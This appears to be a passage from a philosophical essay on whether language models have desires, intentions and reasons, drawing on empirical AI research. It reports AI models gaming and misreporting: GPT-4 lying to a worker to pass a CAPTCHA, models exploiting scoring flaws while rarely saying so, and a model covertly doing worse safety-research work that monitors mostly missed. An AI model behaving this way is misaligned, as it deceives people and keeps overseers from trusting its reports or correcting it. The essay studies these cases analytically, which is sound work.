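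P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ, the standard normal distribution function, converts the fraction into a probability. Suppose a cool room has an average utility of 2, a quiet room has an average utility of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then (2 − 1)/√(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the cool room about 84% of the time.

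The utility function would fit badly if the choices formed cycles, with the model choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and that the chance of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. The more capable models also valued a gamble at close to the expected utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two options, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

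This result is better evidence of wanting than a utility function fitted to a motor on a timer, because the function here covers many outcomes and partly predicts choices of another kind. But the choices in the main experiment had no consequences. A model could also rank outcomes consistently because it had learned consistent beliefs about what people prefer. And the questions required a choice, so no single answer could show that a model was indifferent between two outcomes.

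*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, tested surveys that researchers use to measure models' cultural values. The models' expressed preferences changed considerably with the format of the questions, and a model's answers in one area did not reliably predict its answers in others. A single survey is therefore poor evidence of what a model wants. These results don't show that models want nothing, since some human preferences also shift with wording.

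It is better to test what models do. Daily Nous (2025) quotes a report in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, assessed the welfare of Claude 4. Eleos AI carried out part of the assessment. Across several kinds of experiment, Claude avoided activities that could contribute to harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical interactions. We would expect this of a model trained to avoid harm, but the preference is no less Claude's, for the same reasons that the sheepdog's keenness to herd is its own.

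In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared Claude models' stated preferences with their choices. They asked the models which topics they preferred, let them move around a virtual environment and select topics, and then attached costs and rewards to the options. The models' stated preferences correlated reliably with their choices, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. Their answers to a wellbeing questionnaire, however, changed between prompts that meant the same thing.

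A choice with a downside is better evidence of a preference than a survey answer because it shows the preference competing with something else. But the downsides in such an experiment are only descriptions in a prompt. A model playing a character who likes philosophy might accept them too, because the character would.

### Plans and intentions inside the network

A model might also have something like Bratman's intentions, which settle what to do and guide later planning. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's episode *Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams lists five marks of an intention. An intention directs behaviour towards an outcome, can concern the near or distant future, can be more or less abstract, commits the agent to one course of action, and takes part in planning. Williams compares this list with two kinds of state inside language models.

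Language models have internal states, called function vectors, that help them carry out a task shown by examples in the prompt. Given the pairs "rich, poor" and "big, small", followed by "up", a model will write "down". When researchers inserted the function vector for opposites while the model was processing the single word "common", it produced "rare", although nothing in the prompt indicated that it should give an opposite. So the state in some sense represents the task, and it also causes the model to carry it out.

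The other kind comes from research at Anthropic on how Claude writes verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". A state that promotes "rabbit" was already active before the model wrote the first word of that line, and it affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. This resembles choosing a goal and then working out how to reach it.

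Williams thinks these states fall furthest short of intentions on commitment. While "rabbit" was active, so were states for other rhymes, such as "habit", and all of them influenced the line. The model might end the line differently if we ran it again. Someone who intends to meet a friend for lunch doesn't also intend to be on a plane at that time, even if both appeal to her. States that favor different endings at once are more like competing desires than like an intention. An agent might make up for this by writing down a plan. A coding agent that writes a plan and follows it for an hour has settled on one course of action and can refer to the plan when it decides what to do next, so the plan serves some of the functions of an intention.

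Other experiments show that models represent what they are going to write, but their results differ on whether models use these representations. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues could read features of a whole response from a model's internal state before it wrote anything, including the response's length and its answer to a multiple-choice question. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found information about a coming rhyme at the end of the previous line in three families of models. But when they swapped internal states between runs, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on that information. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report that adding a vector at the end of the previous line could change the rhyme and the words leading up to it in models with as few as a billion parameters.

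These results may be compatible. If adding a vector changes a rhyme, the model can use information at that point, but it may not normally do so. Similarly, a driver who usually finds her way without a signpost would still follow one if somebody put it up.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that for those who define beliefs and desires by internal states, it should be easier to tell whether a language model has them, because we can inspect every part of it. Friedman and Duede (2026), however, argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching internal states with beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile, and that research should start from behaviour. The experiments on rhyme support a moderate version of this view, since the researchers could recognise a plan only by its effect on what the model wrote.

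### Whether models act for the reasons they give

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep machines out. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When the testers prompted GPT-4 to reason in writing, it wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot" and then deceived the worker. Its prompt gave it the goal of getting past the puzzle, but nobody had told it to lie.

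The reasoning a model writes before it acts looks like practical reasoning, but it can make sense of the act without having led to it. In the same way, Larry wanted a cream soda when he went to the barber, but that wasn't why he went. To test whether the reasoning led to a model's answer, researchers change something that might affect the answer and check whether it appears in the written reasoning.

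In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models several worked examples before asking them a multiple-choice question. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

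In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in how a program scored them. They did so more than 99% of the time, but in most environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

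All these models are at least a year and a half old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The percentages also come largely from questions that a model could answer without written reasoning. When a problem is too hard to answer that way, the written reasoning must contribute to the answer, so it is more likely to include the real considerations.

People also fail to mention what influenced their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. We don't conclude that shoppers never act for reasons. When a model doesn't mention a hint, such as a professor's opinion, the hint may have caused its answer without being its reason, as the position of the stockings did for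 the shoppers. Or the model may have taken the professor's opinion as a reason and not said so. Its explanation is inaccurate in both cases.

Some of what models report about themselves depends on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activity and asked what it noticed. In certain conditions, models detected the concept and named it correctly. A model that can do this has some access to its internal states, but noticing a concept is much easier for it than knowing why it acted.

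Giving a reason also involves standing by it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then pressed it to use morally loaded terms and presented an invented finding that contradicted one of its assumptions. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take back what it had said. This is only one answer from one model, and politicians often do the same, but it suggests a difference between producing a good argument and treating it as one's own.

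### When a model does worse work without saying so

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks and changed how they described the purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when they described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

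The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, would trouble a person too, and OpenAI says the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. Instead it did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it.

A simple belief-desire explanation is that the language model wants to avoid contributing to something it considers wrong and believes that leaving the work unfinished will achieve this. The experiment is a little like the one with rats and devalued food. The researchers kept the task much the same but changed its purpose, and the model did less. Abandoning a working solution is also what we would expect of someone who doesn't want the work to succeed.

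But the doubts could have lowered the model's performance without being its reason for doing worse. They might have disrupted its work, much as the climber's thought made him so nervous that he let go of the rope. Or the doubts and the poor work might have a common cause. Stories about AI systems that sabotage their makers' research are familiar, so the words "safety research" might prompt the model to play a character who has doubts and works badly. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, so the model may also have learned a habit that certain words trigger, regardless of what it wants. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

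Further experiments could help separate these explanations. Researchers could keep the language of safety research but give the model a task that nobody would object to, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a report. If the model still did the task badly, a habit would be the more likely explanation. Researchers could also block the model's usual way of failing. If it then found another way to leave the work unfinished, that would be evidence of an aim, as it is when a robot tries a second window after the first one sticks.

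The result also counts against the suggestion that a chatbot's one stable aim is to please the user, because researchers who ask for good work aren't pleased to get bad work. A defender could reply that the model was trying to look cooperative, which usually pleases people. But the model could have pleased them more easily by finishing the task, so it must also have wanted something else.

### Sampling and choosing

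Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible for what they do.

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, which means that its states have meaning for the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
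4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot regard their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

The title refers to how a model selects each token. Suppose the model at the window assigns a probability of 0.7 to the command "open", 0.2 to "fan" and 0.1 to "wait". The program draws one command at random with these probabilities, so given the same input it would open the window about seven times in ten. Keshet points out that randomness doesn't make an act anyone's own, even if the draw could look like choosing among alternatives. Keshet says the same of models that reason at length. They may write several candidate answers and select the most common one, but they don't recognise the answers as competing reasons or endorse one of them.

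Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. But engineers can also make a model always take the most probable token, which removes the randomness, so sampling can't be what prevents a model from choosing. It matters more why "open" had a probability of 0.7. Suppose that probability falls to 0.02 when we add to the prompt that there is smoke outside, and rises again when we add that the smoke is only steam from a kitchen. The probabilities then depend on considerations for and against opening the window, and the draw only selects among the acts that are still likely. Similarly, a person who tossed a coin between two good restaurants would still have had reasons for not considering the bad ones.

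*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) offers a related argument. A language model could be described as just a machine for multiplying numbers. Calling it a next-token predictor already goes beyond that, because it mentions what training optimised the model to do. The same kind of reasoning gives us grounds to go a little further and use higher-level descriptions, which may include "It left the window shut because of the smoke."

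Keshet's account of training, in which models learn from text that others have written and sampling plays no part, also describes only the first phase. Reinforcement learning lets the model generate its own responses and rewards the better ones. What the model writes during training therefore has consequences that shape what it writes later.

Keshet could accept all of this and reply that the words still mean nothing to the model, just as "22°C" means nothing to a thermometer. The argument would then depend on intrinsic intentionality and no longer on sampling. Keshet supports that step by arguing that a model trained on text deals only in symbols, which it can't connect with the world. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a capable enough model could form hypotheses about the world that produced the text, and that many models now process images too. Keshet doubts that the images contribute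 much. Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, a being can act on what it wants without being responsible, as a dog does when it digs up a bone.

### How the evidence bears on theories of desire

Experiments on behaviour and internal states bear directly on some theories of desire and hardly at all on others.

| Theory | What the evidence supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Agents pursue an objective by various means within a session | Whether any aim survives a change of wording |
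| Interpretationism | Wants help predict what chatbots and coding agents do | Which wants predict best, and whether they belong to a character |
| Evaluation | Models describe outcomes as good, and their choices partly agree | Whether anything seems good to them |
| Schroeder's reward theory | Reward shapes what models are disposed to do | Whether they represent anything as a reward, and what happens when training stops |
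| Functionalism | Models show some of the usual causes and effects of wanting | Whether they show enough of them |
| Need, for Boden | Nothing so far | Whether anything matters to a model |
| Feeling | Nothing so far | Whether models feel pleasure or displeasure |

The disposition theory gets the most support, at least for agents that work on a task over many steps. On that theory, a coding agent that keeps trying to make a program pass its tests wants it to pass, even if the want lasts only an hour and came from the user. The case is weaker for a chatbot that answers a single question, because it has little chance to try another means when one fails.

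On Schroeder's theory, desires drive learning, but developers normally stop adjusting a model's internal numbers before they release it. The model can still learn within a conversation from examples and corrections in the prompt. This counts as learning in Schroeder's sense only if something in the model works as a reward signal during the conversation, and the model could adapt to a correction without one.

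The feeling-based theory is the hardest to test. A dog's yelp is some evidence of pain, because the dog didn't learn to yelp by studying descriptions of pain. A language model has learned from an enormous number of descriptions of people's feelings, so it could write "I'd be so glad of some cool air" whether or not it felt anything. It would be better evidence if a model trained on text that never mentioned feelings began to describe them, but removing every trace of feeling from the training text would be very difficult.
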